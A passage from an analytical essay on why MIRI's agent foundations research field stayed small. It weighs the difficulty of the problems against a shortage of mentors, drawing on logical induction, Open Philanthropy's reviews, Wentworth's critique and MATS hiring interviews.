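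The 2016 paper appeared nine months after Garrabrant's arrival. All five authors are listed as participants in MIRI's workshops, and they thanked people from the summer fellowship and several MIRIx groups for contributing. So for a year or two, MIRI had a hard problem that people with very different amounts of experience could contribute to. Even if difficulty kept newcomers out of some parts of the field, it did not keep them out of all of it.

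The paper left four problems open, and these were less inviting:

- Choosing what to think about. Nobody can ask a logical inductor to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example, and leave other questions for later.
- Reasoning about impossible situations. In 1993 a mathematician could say something sensible about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, logic allowed anything at all to follow. An agent faces the same difficulty when it considers actions that its code will not take, and there is no guarantee that a logical inductor handles such cases well.
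- Learning from old evidence. Astronomers had long known that Newton's equations gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and it counted in Einstein's favour when his new theory explained it. Logical inductors get better at using old data, but they come up with theories only by trying every efficient way of detecting a pattern.
- Efficiency. The question is whether a cut-down version could work in practice.

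The last problem suited a beginner best. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested choosing a narrow domain and a set of simple traders, using standard machine learning methods to find approximately stable prices, and seeing whether the program learned to respect logical patterns. A good student could try that in a few months and would get a clear answer. But it is an engineering experiment, and success would not help anyone understand impossible situations, the problem that matters most for decision theory.

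A few people did build on the result. Wentworth wrote his proof about logical inductors at MIRI's 2019 summer fellowship. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes Garrabrant's framework as the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and uses it as a starting point. But a critic noted at the time that the people blogging about the result already had close ties to MIRI. A breakthrough in a growing field would normally produce many more than a few papers in eight years. However, MIRI turned to other work in 2017 and made most of its research private in 2018, which gave outsiders less to build on, so we cannot attribute all of the slow follow-up to the difficulty of the remaining problems.

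### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Shortly before *Logical Induction* came out, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy completed a review of MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers took part (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer.

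Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. Most of the reviewers considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its reviewer. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Seven people had written the four results already in draft or finished, which implies slow progress even if several worked part-time.

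The work reviewed was not a fair sample of MIRI's best, because MIRI favoured results by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. The logical induction result had not yet been written up, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would need more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the verdict is weaker evidence that the research was poor, but the verdict would still show how hard it was to interest capable outsiders.

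The comparison with an unsupervised student also lends some support to the mentor explanation. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. MIRI's senior researchers never had experienced supervisors in agent foundations, because the field was too new. They may have been slow partly because nobody could warn them off bad ideas. If so, their slow progress is a poor measure of how hard the problems were. But the advisers were giving a general impression of students and had no evidence about how much supervision would have helped MIRI.

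The advisers also doubted the work's relevance, and strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. By 2023 MIRI's own researchers had come to think such a short timetable likely, with a median estimate of nine years to AGI. A mathematician who accepted the advisers' view could have turned down agent foundations without thinking its problems too hard.

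These judgements directly affected the size of the team. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year because it had doubts about the research. MIRI (2016) still hoped to double its research team with this and other donations.

Open Philanthropy soon increased its funding. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Its view of the advantages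 and drawbacks had hardly changed when it renewed its support in 2019.

One strong result therefore persuaded a sceptical funder to pay almost as much per year as it had refused to pay the year before. We can't tell from this whether more money would have enlarged the agent foundations team, because the grant was for MIRI as a whole and came in the year that MIRI began moving its effort to the engineering programme.

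### Reasons for carrying on

During the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, the employee who counted the agent foundations team among MIRI's successes added that many of the team's ideas had become basic to discussions of agency across AI. The employee did not name any, though *Embedded Agency* probably supports the claim. But an idea can become popular without attracting people to develop it further, since researchers can use it in other work.

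Demski kept working on agent foundations because he thought confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was still the main obstacle to making AI safe. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he described tiling as a question about when one intelligence can trust another. An answer might show when AI systems would want to preserve their own safety features while modifying themselves, and when people could justifiably trust an AI system whose actions they cannot predict in detail.

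Demski thought that newcomers could help. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he offered to mentor people on the tiling problem through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, from January to April 2025. They would work ten hours a week, or about 150 hours in total, on designing decision theories that an agent would not want to replace and on proving that such agents tile. Demski, a senior researcher, had a piece of the problem to share and time to supervise it, but nobody was paying him to do so. He also found collaborators outside MIRI's old team, publishing *Understanding Trust* with Hsia and Rapoport later that year.

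Another theorist has argued that MIRI's history is poor evidence that agent foundations is hard. The theorist greatly admired MIRI's work but thought that little of it had aimed directly at a general theory of agency, and that someone who did aim at one could expect fairly fast progress. This claim rests on the theorist's own experience, and others would need to see the resulting theory to judge it.

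### Wentworth on easy problems

In December 2024 Wentworth offered a different explanation for why so few people work on the hardest parts of alignment. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thought the field rewards people for working on whatever is easy, regardless of whether it matters.

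He imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on a scheme in which AI systems debate each other, and he gets some small but visible results, which encourage him and his funders to continue. After many such cases, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems, even if nobody decided that those problems were the important ones.

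Some people never get as far as Alice. Wentworth thought that when newcomers first see the real difficulty and don't know where to begin, they often switch to something easier within seconds and then justify the switch. They may say that the easier version is a useful step, or that future AI systems can deal with the rest.

Wentworth thought that people with about as much technical knowledge as a physics postdoc often see ways to start on the hard problems, because they can borrow mathematical tools from other subjects. He gave the people at ILIAD, a conference for alignment theorists, as an example of a group doing this. In his view, the field had recruited too many ordinary science undergraduates through effective altruism clubs. He had tried training people himself and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

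If Wentworth is right, hard problems limit growth because they require unusual recruits. Growth would then require more self-starters from subjects like physics, and extra mentors for the usual applicants would achieve little. But Wentworth did not compare how physicists and other recruits fared, so his argument rests mostly on people he had met.

Readers objected to much of this in the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*. One pointed out that no theoretical argument had ruled out either approach in the example, so Alice might have given up at the first obstacle. Another thought the work required strong independent judgement and a willingness to stay confused for years, which a physics postdoc does not necessarily have. Someone replied that this would create a funding problem, because donors cannot easily tell a good researcher with nothing to show from a bad one. Another commenter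 thought the main problem with agent foundations was the lack of feedback on whether a piece of mathematics would ever be useful in practice.

Leo Gao compared Wentworth with the people who once dismissed large language models as a distraction from real intelligence. GPT-2 was unpopular with many academics, but it turned out to be a step towards much more capable systems. Wentworth accepted that interpretability might be on track to solve the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as he expected them to have. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had taken part in Refine and helped organise ILIAD, responded with a parody about a physicist called John who finds it easier to dismiss other people's research than to understand it. In early 2026 a reviewer wrote that Wentworth had been wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS trainees, and that most of what he criticised was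 a sensible preference for problems people could make progress on.

A researcher whom MIRI had once supported commented that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people took this to mean that every similar approach was doomed, and that MIRI's extreme pessimism discouraged people who might otherwise have tried. The researcher thought that MIRI had made important progress but could have done much more, and blamed poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research. If so, the leaders' pessimism helped keep the field small, and its size is weaker evidence that they were right.

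### Mentors are scarce in growing fields too

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. A major constraint for technical organisations was the shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even organisations with money could not take many juniors, because mentoring gets worse when a senior researcher supervises too many people. They therefore hired only people who needed little supervision, which kept out promising candidates.

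MATS Research gave almost exactly the mentor explanation for agent foundations, but it was describing a rapidly growing field, so a shortage of mentors cannot by itself stop a field from growing. The length of the queue for mentors depends on how many people want to join, while the field's growth depends on how many successors each mentor trains and how many people arrive already trained.

Most of AI safety can train and recruit researchers more easily than agent foundations can. The interviewees most wanted what MATS Research calls "Iterators", researchers who can quickly run experiments on someone else's agenda. A trainee can become useful without inventing an agenda, and may later supervise others on the same one. Companies can also recruit experienced software engineers who need to learn only the safety part of the job. Agent foundations has little work for Iterators because so much of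 it consists of deciding what to study. The same number of mentors would therefore produce fewer successors there, and the difficulty of the problems would make a shortage of mentors more damaging.

The MATS interviews are limited as evidence because they were a synthesis of impressions, and MATS Research did not report how many of the 23 mentioned each problem. Some large organisations could have absorbed more people but faced internal limits on hiring. Several organisations warned that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. The number of people employed in AI safety may therefore have grown faster than the number who could lead research.

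Other kinds of theory would be a closer comparison. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, the theory team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), and singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how AI models learn, all depend on difficult mathematics and a few experts. If one of them grew quickly from a similar start, we could look for what it did differently from MIRI. If all stayed small, the cause is probably something common to theoretical work.

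It is unclear how many people each group has had from year to year, and any count would depend on where one draws the boundaries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* sorts current work by agenda, but says that much of the most interesting work ended up under "miscellaneous" and that this casts doubt on its categories. Attendance at a conference like ILIAD would be no better as a measure of the number of independent researchers, since it also includes students and visitors from other subjects.

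Comments on these agendas do at least show that not all supporters of theory shared MIRI's verdict. One LessWrong reader agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI had been funding would probably not yield much, but was optimistic about singular learning theory and several other approaches. The reader thought the two men had never turned their attention to most of these. Theorists may therefore still have worthwhile work to do even if one set of problems is abandoned.

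### What AI assistance would change

AFFINE's organisers expected AI systems to help more with well-specified mathematics than with finding the right questions. Demski had been able to keep making progress with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, and the organisers found a later model, Claude Fable, much better still for technical mathematics. But there is no known correct answer to check against when deciding which definition of trust is worth studying.

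The MATS interviews support the same conclusion, although their evidence comes mainly from programming. Experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did, because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted it, and other people had to rewrite it later. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected "Connectors", people who create new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years. MATS Research told a reader who asked that it had not formally checked how well a similar report from 2024 had held up.

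If AI systems do help with well-posed mathematics, mentor capacity could rise or fall. Quicker checks on proofs could make self-starters more common and free mentors from routine work. However, apprentices have traditionally learned by working on small, well-defined problems, and a mentor who can give these to a machine has less reason to take an apprentice.

If AI systems remain poor at choosing questions, the few people who can teach that judgement become more important. AFFINE's organisers also said that people find it hard to evaluate work they could not do themselves. A field that handed its research to AI systems would still need some people who understood the problem well enough to reject a plausible but useless answer. But if the systems learn to choose good questions, they could act as mentors or do the research themselves, and the number of human researchers would no longer be a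 good measure of the field's progress.

Experience with these tools may also help show what held the field back. If researchers such as Demski now solve problems they had been stuck on for years, the field was held back partly by a shortage of mathematical labour, which a larger team could have supplied. If they prove many more theorems but still cannot say when one agent should trust another, the difficulty lies in the concepts. So far there are only a few personal reports, which are too recent to settle the question.

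### Applying the predictions

If a shortage of mentors had limited growth, good candidates would have failed to find supervision. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a physics PhD student offered to be an underpaid assistant to "someone with grand theoretical ambitions" while learning the field. The student knew of nowhere to apply except MATS, and expected to end up on an easy problem there. AFFINE also had far more applicants than places for its 2026 seminar. So there was some unmet demand, but there is no known case of MIRI turning away, for lack of a supervisor, someone who later did important work in agent foundations. During 2021 and 2022, MIRI was not trying to expand the team.

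If the problems themselves limited growth, people who had years of a good mentor's time should still have failed to become independent. This is the most useful prediction, but it remains almost untested because hardly anyone in agent foundations has had that much supervision. MIRI mostly hired people who were already nearly independent, and the later programmes gave their trainees a few months at most. A low success rate after such short training is not evidence against either explanation.

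If the field had lacked only apprentices, its senior researchers should have made good progress themselves. Their record is mixed. Logical induction shows that a small team could make a major advance on an old problem. Yet the 2014 agenda's questions about decision theory and self-trust are still open, and the people who wrote that agenda eventually stopped working on it. Teaching duties do not explain this, because MIRI's researchers spent most of their time on other things. Secrecy, a lack of outside collaborators and the shift to engineering explain some of it, but the stalled work is still the strongest evidence that the problems themselves were an obstacle.

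People who leave and do well elsewhere were probably not held back by a lack of talent. Christiano, Leike and Hubinger all became leading figures in alignment research on machine learning after working with MIRI. *Logical Induction* had five authors. Critch and Taylor had left by the end of 2017, and none of the five was doing agent foundations research at MIRI after June 2024. Success elsewhere is consistent with the problems being unusually hard, but better resources or a preference for machine learning could also explain it.

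Hard problems should also make self-starters rare, whereas a shortage of mentors alone should not. Garrabrant, LaVictoire and Wentworth all began their research without a supervisor, the first two before MIRI hired them. These are only three people in more than a decade, but nobody knows how many others seriously tried. LaVictoire needed other people to find his mistakes, and Garrabrant had friends to work with from the start. Even people who did not need a mentor seem to have needed others nearby who understood the problem in order to make progress.
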